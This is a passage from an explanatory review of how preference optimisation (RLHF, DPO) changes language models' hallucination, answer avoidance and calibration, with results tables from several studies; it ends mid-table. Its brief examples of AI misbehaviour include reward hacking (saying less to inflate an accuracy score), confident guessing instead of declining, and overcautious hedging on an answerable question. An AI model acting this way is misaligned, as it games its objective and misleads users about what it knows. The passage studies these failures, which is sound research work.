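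The contractors also looked for made-up content in tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article. Ouyang and colleagues report made-up content in 21% of cases for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3, but this comparison leaves out the instruction-tuned models in between. In a chart in its announcement, OpenAI put the rates for all model sizes combined at 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the instruction-tuned models and 17.2% for InstructGPT. So instruction tuning removed most of the made-up content, and the models that went through preference training produced it more than twice as often as the instruction-tuned ones.

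Answer length may be part of the explanation, because a longer summary gives a model more chances to invent a detail. Based on a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction-tuned models sometimes wrote very short or degenerate text. A summary that copies one sentence from an article contains no invented details, but few people would find it useful.

PPO on its own also lowered reading comprehension scores. SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage and expects "Not in background" when the passage doesn't contain the answer. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest instruction-tuned model scored 65.9, the PPO model 52.0 and InstructGPT 69.9. On DROP, which requires some calculation from a passage, the scores were 35.9, 27.8 and 33.3, in the same order. Mixing pretraining text into PPO training, as InstructGPT does, reversed most of these losses,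 but a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not, even at 100 times the usual strength in tests on the smallest model.

None of these comparisons shows the same model before and after PPO. The instruction-tuned models in the results went through their training examples 16 times. PPO started from separate models that went through the examples only twice, mixed with 10% pretraining text. This mismatch may explain some of the differences between the stages, in either direction.

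### GPT-4's gain on TruthfulQA

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on the same test, TruthfulQA. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. One example question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The trained model chose "Yes, you can teach an old dog new tricks" over the proverb, which is presumably more common online.

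On multiple-choice questions from the exams that OpenAI tried, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. This fits the view that RLHF changes which of its possible answers a model gives but adds little knowledge.

However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, and it published no score for a GPT-4 that had only been through instruction tuning. The report also gives a gain of 19 percentage points on the company's internal factuality tests. People sometimes cite this figure as an effect of RLHF, but it compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, so it includes everything that changed between the two generations. (In the same report, calibration got worse after post-training.)

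### Gains from DPO in open models

Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers tested the same model after each training stage. The table gives the scores Lambert and colleagues report for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Instruction-tuned | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 84.4 | 86.6 | +2.2 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 55.7 | 55.4 | −0.3 |
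| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 88.0 | 88.8 | +0.8 |
| MATH (harder maths problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | −3.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.6 | 94.2 | +0.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.7 | 97.2 | +1.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming, stricter tests) | 93.3 | 93.9 | +0.6 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | +2.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, corrected for length) | 30.4 | 49.8 | +19.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | −2.2 |

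Seven scores rose and three fell. The average rose from 77.5 to 79.6, but without AlpacaEval 2 it would have risen by less than 0.3 points. AlpacaEval 2 is the only benchmark in the list scored by a language model's choice between answers, so it measures roughly what DPO trains.

The gains on MMLU and IFEval are still improvements in reliability over the instruction-tuned model. The share of MMLU questions the model got wrong fell from 15.6% to 13.4%, and the higher IFEval score means that it obeyed more of the constraints users might set. But recall of facts did not improve, and maths performance fell until the final stage, RLVR, raised the MATH score to 67.3. The safety score recovered only partly, to 86.7.

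In an experiment with Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answers from its DPO data and used them for more instruction tuning. This lowered the model's score on every evaluation, while DPO on the full pairs raised performance. The good answers were the same in both cases, so the benefit must have come from the contrast with the bad ones rather than from extra training on good ones. This fits the delta learning hypothesis. If the model could already write about as well as the chosen answers, it had little to gain from copying them.

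DPO also made the 7-billion-parameter model a better starting point for the next stage, RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR from both the instruction-tuned model and the DPO model. Both improved, but the one that started from DPO generally finished with higher scores. The gap nearly closed on some tests that RLVR targets directly and that were hard to improve further after DPO, such as the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. So for skills with checkable answers, RLVR can later provide some of the gains that DPO does.

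### Ranking answers by factual accuracy

In the experiments so far, people or models ranked the answers by general quality. But DPO works with any ranking, and several groups have used it to train directly for factual accuracy. A developer could have a model write two short biographies of the same person, break each into separate claims and check the claims against an encyclopedia. If the encyclopedia supports 8 of 10 claims in one biography and 5 of 10 in the other, the more accurate biography becomes the chosen answer. The model is then trained with ordinary DPO. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) takes this approach and reports that the hard part is constructing pairs that encourage factuality.

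In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue for preference optimisation partly by conceding the critics' point. They found that the usual sequence of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning does not make models more accurate and often makes them produce more false statements. They trace the problem to both stages. In particular, training a model on facts it hasn't met before can encourage it to make things up. If an example answer names the architect of an obscure building the model has never read about, the model can't connect the name to anything it knows, and may instead learn that a good answer names an architect.

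Lin and colleagues' remedy changes both stages, with factuality-aware instruction tuning followed by DPO that also accounts for factual accuracy. The resulting models gave more factual answers and still followed instructions. If that result holds generally, the fabrications in InstructGPT's summaries came from what the comparisons rewarded, and better comparisons could remove them. Because instruction tuning changed too, the improvement cannot be attributed to DPO alone.

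An accuracy score is still only a proxy for accuracy. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* cites earlier findings that a model trained to maximise a reward without restraint learns to exploit the reward's flaws. If the score is the share of claims that are correct, a model can raise it by saying less, since three safe, correct claims score higher than ten claims with one error. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to summaries and, as its title indicates, draws its preferences from several flawed measures. A model then gains less by exploiting a flaw in one measure, provided the others don't share it.

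### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

The main objection to this case is that trained models get more questions right but also more wrong, because they leave fewer unanswered. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about the largest city near a given place, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. Each question came in 15 wordings. They sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where an avoidant answer declines, digresses or otherwise fails to answer the question.

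Models tuned to follow instructions were correct more often than raw ones, but they were also incorrect more often because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The remaining avoidance did little good, since models rarely avoided hard questions more than easy ones. Even at the lowest level of difficulty, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct. In a separate survey, people who checked the models' output often accepted wrong answers, and reliably caught them at only a few levels of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that human oversight is a poor safeguard wherever the truth is critical.

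This is a serious finding about tuned models, but the study cannot show that preference optimisation caused it. The tuned group includes BLOOMz, which had instruction tuning but no preference training, and the researchers report that their observations apply to the BLOOM family as well. Two of the tuned GPT models also had only supervised training. The LLaMA pairs compare a base model with a chat model that went through RLHF, with no intermediate model to isolate the effect of RLHF. In the GPT series, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, which differ in size by a factor of 500 as well as in training. Size matters even without tuning, since larger raw models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones.

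Much of the raw models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could read as an answer, which is not evidence of prudence. A model that continues "Add 3913 and 92" with another exercise has made no error, but it hasn't recognised the limits of its knowledge either. Zhou and colleagues note that when tuned models avoid a question, they more often say that they don't know. They call this a positive trend, although it is too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

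One of their measures is the share of incorrect answers among all answers that are not correct. In the TruthfulQA results for the largest models, with non-answers counted as avoidance, this share is 67% for the instruction-tuned model and 99% for the PPO model under the plain prompt. PPO thus made the model much more prone to answer wrongly instead of declining, yet it also halved the number of false answers, so both sides can cite the same evidence. The two results are compatible because the measure covers only questions the model doesn't answer correctly, and PPO made those rarer. With the cautious prompt, the share is 19% for the instruction-tuned model and 14% for the PPO model. At least in this case, preference training left the model able to decline but made it less likely to do so unless asked to be careful.

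Preference training can even make a model too cautious. InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told their contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Zhou and colleagues say that tuning has usually penalised hedging, and they propose training models towards the right level of avoidance. The disagreement is more about what developers have chosen to reward than about the method.

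Zhou and colleagues have since collected dozens of similar failures in models they could not include in their study, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These hand-picked examples from 2024 show that the problem persisted in later models, but not how common it was.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a more general explanation for confident errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They show that the objectives used in training would lead a model to make errors even if its training data contained none. In one example, they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. This could happen because a model can't work out the title of a particular dissertation from other text it has read, but sentences of the form "his dissertation was called..." always go on to name one.

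A model may make some errors before preference optimisation begins, and it matters whether later stages teach it not to guess when it is unsure. Most tests don't penalise guessing, so developers have little reason to teach this. Supporters of preference optimisation can fairly reply that this incentive affects every stage of training.

Higher benchmark accuracy is weaker evidence of reliability when a model can gain it by guessing at questions it used to skip. Suppose an instruction-tuned model takes an exam of 100 questions with four options each, answers 60 correctly and skips the other 40. Preference training adds no knowledge, but the model now guesses at those 40 and gets 10 right. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, and its wrong answers rise from 0 to 30. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 2, its score would fall from 60 to 10.

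Nobody can tell from accuracy alone how much of the gain in Tülu 3 is of this kind. MMLU and PopQA are scored by exact match, so a declined question counts as a failure. The model scored about 55% on PopQA at all three stages, which means it declined or wrongly answered roughly 45% of the questions each time. The split between declined and wrong answers could have changed a lot between stages without affecting the score.

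Developers' reports on their newest models do not isolate the effect of preference optimisation on reliability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the documentation for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 2026. All of it covered dozens of capability and safety tests, but none of it included calibration results. Even complete figures for how often a finished model errs or declines would reflect all of its training, from pretraining to the last round of reinforcement learning. The released versions of Tülu 3 are more useful because anyone with enough computing power could put the same questions to the instruction-tuned model and the DPO model and count the right, wrong and declined answers separately.

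## The case that preference optimisation makes models overconfident

Base models are often well calibrated, but critics argue that preference optimisation makes models overconfident by raising their confidence much more than their accuracy. These critics can accept that it also leads models to give more correct answers.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from a subset of MMLU and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D. The pretrained model's bars lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. The post-trained model, labelled PPO in the plot, is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.074.

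The ECE of 0.074 may understate GPT-4's overconfidence in its chosen answers, because the plot covers all four options and not just the one the model chose. A model that always gives its chosen option 95% and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of 0.20 on the chosen options alone. The other three options get 1.7% each, but each is correct 8.3% of the time, a gap of about 6.7 points. Averaged over all four options, the ECE is 0.10, half as large. If OpenAI calculated its figure this way, 0.074 means that GPT-4 was overconfident in its chosen answers by about 15 points.

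That could be moderate or extreme, depending on how many questions the model got right. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the full MMLU. A model with that accuracy that was completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of only 0.068 on this measure, so GPT-4's accuracy on the subset must have been lower. OpenAI did not publish that accuracy, and the report does not list the questions in the subset or give their number. A fall in accuracy probably doesn't explain the change, because the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on the exams OpenAI tried.

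The plots also don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because GPT-4's post-training included supervised examples too, and OpenAI shows no plot for a model that had only the supervised part. The comparison therefore shows that post-training as a whole harmed calibration in one model, on one kind of question. It has remained influential even so, and in 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still cited the GPT-4 report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

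### Why cross-entropy favours calibration

The theoretical case starts from the loss that each stage of training minimises. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute base models' calibration to training on cross-entropy loss, because a miscalibrated model could lower that loss with a simple adjustment.

In their example, a model is 70% confident in its favoured answer but right only 60% of the time. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every phrasing of that answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a factor of 0.64, the model's confidence after rescaling is 60%. This reduces the average cross-entropy for whether the favoured answer is right from 0.696 to 0.673.

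The same calculation works for any confidence *c* and accuracy *a*. Multiplying by a factor of e<sup>*t*</sup> changes the average loss by

$$\log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{t}\bigr) - a\,t.$$

At *t* = 0 this expression has a slope of *c* − *a*. If confidence is higher than accuracy, the slope is positive and a small reduction in *t* lowers the loss, while if confidence is lower, a small increase does. When the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no change in *t* lowers the loss.

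Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem concerns rules that adjust the probability of a model's favoured answer by a factor that depends only on the model's sampling confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such rule would lower its cross-entropy on those questions.

The theorem doesn't show that any real model is calibrated. For that, the researchers rely on two further claims, which they support with partial proofs and experiments. The first is that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The second is that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer, counting answers with the same meaning as one. A model can only make "Canberra" less likely by changing the probability of each word as it writes,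 including the first, so it needs some estimate of which answers each opening would lead to.

A reward objective does not guarantee calibration. Moving probability to the best-scoring answer raises the expected reward, however confident the model already is. The KL penalty eventually stops the increase in probability, but where it stops depends on β and the starting probabilities, and nothing in the objective ties it to the model's accuracy. The theory linking cross-entropy to calibration covers instruction tuning, which minimises cross-entropy on the words of the answers, but not DPO, which applies cross-entropy to predictions of raters' preferences.

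However, the lack of a calibration guarantee does not imply overconfidence, because the theorem is equally consistent with a preference-trained model being underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but that their theory does not rule it out.

The theory also applies only to questions and answers that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA does not, because it tests popular misconceptions. If most of the text about a question repeats a myth, a base model can match that text perfectly and still be confidently wrong. A base model's calibration therefore does not guarantee that it is reliable on the questions where InstructGPT and GPT-4 improved most.

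### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Each model saw five sample questions with answers, then answered each new question 50 times. Depending on the test, it had to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for maths only) step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. In more than 650 of these evaluations, the researchers compared sampling confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

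Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

On school maths problems, base models that reasoned step by step before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the 50 replies. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on harder competition problems. Models can therefore be miscalibrated without preference training, and preference-trained models can be underconfident as well as overconfident.

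Under the theory, calibration should be poorer with step-by-step reasoning, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen base models and each style of reply to predict the model's mix of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the mix well, the model tended to be well calibrated, and the worst cases mostly involved step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, at least on school maths.

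Most of the post-trained models had gone through several stages, so the overall comparison can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Because both later versions come from the same base model, this is much stronger evidence that preference optimisation harms calibration than the GPT-4 plots are. However, the comparison covers only one model family and one DPO recipe, and it does not include RLHF with PPO.

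*Know When You're Wrong* compares three ways of further training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning: supervised examples, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. All three used the same data, covering seven benchmarks. Supervised training restored well-calibrated token confidence. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it left the underlying miscalibration in place. The result fits the theory, since the data were the same and the losses differed. However, each version was tested on the tasks it was trained on, so the experiment is not evidence that supervised training would produce calibrated answers to unfamiliar questions.

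### Preference collapse

The theory explains why preference optimisation might fail to keep a model calibrated, but not why its confidence should rise. Confidence might rise because RLHF can turn a moderate preference among raters into near certainty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form *preference collapse*, in which the trained model virtually disregards the minority's preference.

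Suppose users ask for a drink recommendation and 70% of raters prefer "coffee" to "tea". Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for coffee is higher by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The RLHF optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of suggesting coffee by e<sup>0.85/β</sup>, or (7/3)<sup>1/β</sup>. If the reference model suggests each drink half the time and β = 1, the trained model suggests coffee 70% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. If β = 0.1, the odds become (7/3)<sup>10</sup>, about 4,784 to 1, and the model suggests coffee 99.98% of the time. The table gives the trained model's probability of suggesting coffee for other starting points.

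| | Starts at 10% coffee | Starts at 50% | Starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| β = 0.5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Splits of this size are common. Xiao, Li and colleagues cite two earlier RLHF projects in which trained raters disagreed with each other or with the researchers, in 37% of cases in one project and 23% in the other. They also connect collapse with a finding by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) that language models often assign more than 99% of the probability to a population's dominant opinion.

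Preference optimisation can make a calibrated model overconfident on factual questions. Imagine a set of questions, each with two plausible answers. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 50% and is right half the time, so it is calibrated. For each question, the reward model predicts that 70% of raters would prefer one particular answer, and that answer is right 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives the preferred answer 99.98% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, but its ECE also rises from 0 to 0.30, because optimisation has turned the reward model's accurate 70% estimate into near certainty.

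How often this happens depends partly on β, which matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling β and all the rewards leaves the optimum unchanged. Xiao, Li and colleagues add that real reward models tend to overfit their comparisons and so exaggerate raters' preferences. β can then correct for this exaggeration, so we cannot tell from its value alone how strongly a model will collapse.

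Most of their paper concerns a different cause, the reference model's existing bias. Even at β = 1, a model that starts out choosing coffee 90% of the time ends up choosing it 95% of the time, well above the raters' 70%. To measure this kind of bias, the researchers had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B write two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities of the two texts. In most pairs, one text had nearly all of the combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even.

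This comparison probably overstates the effect on a model's opinions, because longer texts have much lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of one half, a 20-token answer is 1,024 times as probable as a 30-token answer, even if both recommend coffee. Xiao, Li and colleagues themselves suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. A model can assign one text a much higher probability than another without strongly favouring the view it expresses, because thousands of other texts express the same view.

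They also tried to prevent collapse by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. In theory, the model would then give coffee exactly 70%, but the smaller model produced unnatural text because the reward model had not learned to give meaningless answers low rewards. The researchers therefore kept the KL penalty for texts that are very unlikely under the reference model and used the bonus for the rest. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this reduced the mismatch between the language model's choices and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Some of the collapse in ordinary RLHF therefore comes from the objective itself and would remain even with a perfect reward model.

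### Raters' taste for familiar text

Confidence can also rise when raters see no difference in quality between two answers. Readers tend to like familiar text, and a base model gives familiar text a high probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence from Zhang and colleagues' *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that human annotators tended to prefer answers to which base models give a higher probability, even among answers matched on correctness. A reward model that learns these preferences perfectly will also favour familiar text, so collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias.

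The effect on the trained model follows from the formula for the RLHF optimum. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's quality *q*(*x*, *y*) and a bonus for familiarity, α log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*), where α measures how much raters care about it. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If several answers have the same quality, the last factor cancels. The trained model's probabilities for those answers are then the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. This is called *sharpening*, and it makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer while keeping their order the same. Because α is divided by β, a slight preference for familiar text can have a large effect when β is small. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, for example, the exponent is 3. If the reference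 model answers Canberra 60% of the time, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%, the trained model gives those answers 89%, 11% and 0.4% of the time.

Canberra is the right answer here, so sharpening helps. Over many questions the effects are mixed. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the reference model gives its favoured answer a 60% probability, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If raters can't tell which answers are right and reward only familiarity, training has the following effect.

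| α/β | Exponent | Confidence in the favoured answer | Overconfidence, in points | Chance that a single reply is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 0 | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 9 | 54% |
| 2 | 3 | 77% | 17 | 55% |
| 10 | 11 | 99% | 39 | 60% |

A single reply becomes more likely to be right, because the model more often gives the answer it already favoured. The gain can't exceed 8 points here, since the favoured answer is right only 60% of the time, but the model becomes overconfident by up to 40 points. Sharpening can therefore raise test scores and worsen calibration without adding knowledge. A test that always takes the model's most probable answer would show no gain.

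The derivation assumes that the preference for familiar text also applies to short factual answers. The evidence for that is indirect, since people usually compare whole replies, in which tone and phrasing matter as well as facts. Also, not every kind of fine-tuning narrows a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that a model's output can also be more varied than its target, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring it closer to the target whether it starts out too varied or too narrow.

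Sharpening may also be less permanent than the formula suggests. To get more varied output, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the prompting method that *Verbalized Sampling* is named after. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This requires no further training, so if it restores variety, the model must still be able to produce the answers it rarely gives to an ordinary request.

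### Calibration errors in released models

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse carries over from chat to exam questions. In their account, a model that has learned to strongly favour one of two answers also learns to put most of its probability on one answer letter, whether or not that letter is correct. They measured how well token confidence was calibrated in four open models, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions from general, medical and elementary science tests. The last column of the table gives ECE on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of school science questions.

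| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, chosen option (%) | ECE, all options (%) | ECE on ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62.3 | 19.5 | 9.5 | 12.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 62.1 | 15.6 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 | 20.1 | 9.1 | 13.2 |

An ECE between 14% and 20% is large enough to mislead anyone who relies on the probabilities. If the Tülu model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 82%, but it got only 62% of the questions right. The figures for all options are the most comparable to GPT-4's 7.4% and are only slightly higher, so most of the apparent contrast between GPT-4 and these much smaller models comes from the choice of measure.

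Xiao, Hou and colleagues call poor calibration a "universal issue" for models trained on preferences, but their sample can't support that. They chose four models with notably poor calibration to test a way of repairing it. They also tried Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, but left it out partly because its calibration was decent and partly because it was unclear which training stages it had been through. The four models show that serious overconfidence occurs, but not how common it is.

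*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also reports high ECE on medical exam questions, at 25.2% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B with instruction tuning and DPO, and 21.2% for GPT-4o. Like the figures in the table, these describe finished models. Without the same measurement before preference optimisation, they can't show how much of the error it caused.

A further problem is that only two of the four models, Olmo 2 and Mistral, clearly had DPO as their last training stage. Xiao, Hou and colleagues list Vicuna as trained with RLHF, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. Vicuna's model card also describes supervised instruction tuning and mentions no preference training. The name they give for the Tülu model indicates the DPO version, but their link leads to the final release, which had also been through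 RLVR.

If Vicuna had no preference training, its ECE of 14.2% can't be a direct result of preference optimisation. It was trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, though, so it may have picked up some habits from a model that did go through RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe another possible source of overconfidence, the chat format itself. Instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user.

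Vicuna's accuracy also makes its ECE hard to compare with the others. Vicuna is right 43% of the time, so its ECE would be 57% if it were always completely certain. Its actual ECE is a quarter of that. The equivalent proportions are about 41% for Olmo 2 and 55% for Mistral. By this measure, the two models with DPO are considerably more overconfident than the one without it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three models also differ in their pretraining and instruction tuning.

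## The case that models keep their sense of uncertainty

An overconfident model may still give lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives some answers 60% confidence, some 70% and some 90%, and is right that often. After preference optimisation, it gives the same answers 73%, 89% and 99.6%. Every figure is now too high, but the order is unchanged, so a user who checks the least confident answers first will catch as many errors as before. Several researchers think preference optimisation mostly has this effect, changing the scale of a model's confidence much more than the knowledge behind it. If they are right, developers can correct the scale after training and keep any gains in accuracy.

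### Temperature scaling

The figures above come from sharpening with an exponent of 2.5. For a question with two options at 0.70 and 0.30, the new probability of the first option is

$$\frac{0.70^{2.5}}{0.70^{2.5} + 0.30^{2.5}} = \frac{0.410}{0.410 + 0.049} = 0.89,$$

which leaves 0.11 for the second. Raising a number to a power multiplies its logarithm by that power, so dividing the logarithms by 2.5 reverses the change. The logarithms of 0.89 and 0.11 are about −0.11 and −2.23. Dividing by 2.5 gives −0.045 and −0.89, which correspond to 0.96 and 0.41. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.70 and 0.30 again.

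This correction is called *temperature scaling*. If *z*<sub>i</sub> is the log-probability of option *i*, the corrected probability at temperature τ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

A temperature τ above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Developers don't know the right temperature in advance, so they choose the τ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of questions with known answers. The most probable option stays the most probable at any temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

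With two options per question, sharpening doesn't change the ranking of answers by confidence across questions either, but with more options it can. For example, if one question has probabilities of 50%, 40%, 5% and 5%, and another has 48%, 18%, 17% and 17%, sharpening with an exponent of 2.5 raises the top answers to 63% and 81%, which reverses their order.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes sampling temperature, which users set by hand to make text more or less varied, from a temperature fitted to labelled data. A developer can use the fitted temperature to rescale only the probabilities used as confidence scores, without changing the text. Raising the sampling temperature does not fix an overconfident tone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tried maximum temperatures, and the models still used expressions of certainty more often than hedges.

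### One temperature for RLHF models

The best-known test of this idea is a short experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). Most of the paper studies Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters without RLHF, and shows that they already have a sense of uncertainty. When the largest model estimated the probability that each of its answers was true, the answers it rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. The researchers also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, but 0.624 on school maths when the training had covered only trivia. Two models of similar ability were each somewhat better at predicting their own successes than the other's, so the predictions reflected more than the difficulty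 of the questions.

The RLHF versions of these models looked very poorly calibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5 for all three evaluations largely fixed the problem. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar pattern in earlier tests of gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. One would expect both results if RLHF had mainly sharpened the models' probabilities. However, the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

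Later results for a single temperature were less encouraging. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a single temperature to general instructions and answers, then tested it on exam questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They compared it with a method that chooses a temperature for each token. The table gives ECE for two chat models trained with RLHF.

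| Model | Test | Uncorrected | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

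Xie and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in a typical reply carry the answer or a fact. A temperature fitted to every token mostly reflects the other tokens, so the model remains overconfident on those few. Their adaptive method adds a small layer that uses the model's internal state to set the temperature for the next token. In training, the layer learns to raise confidence when the model's most likely token matches the example answer and to spread the probability evenly when it doesn't.

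The adaptive method works because the model's internal state contains information about when the model is likely to be wrong. RLHF had therefore not erased that information, but it had done more than scale every probability by the same factor. The method also did not fully repair calibration. On TruthfulQA, its Brier score for the smaller model was 0.264, worse than the 0.218 that would result from reporting the model's overall accuracy, 32.2%, as the confidence for every answer.

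### How well token confidence predicts errors

If a model keeps its sense of uncertainty after preference optimisation, its token probabilities should still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested this on 14 chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They ran almost 600,000 prompts, using five multiple-choice datasets and two prompt wordings, and measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen letter.

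Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, not statistically different from zero. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. Token confidence barely predicted errors in the weakest models but predicted them well in the strongest.

Plaut and colleagues tested whether the models' confidence was useful in practice by letting them abstain whenever it fell below a threshold. They set the threshold using just 20 questions with known answers. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2 and an abstention 0. The table gives scores per 100 questions for six of the models.

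| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Score when always answering | Score with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 0.694 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
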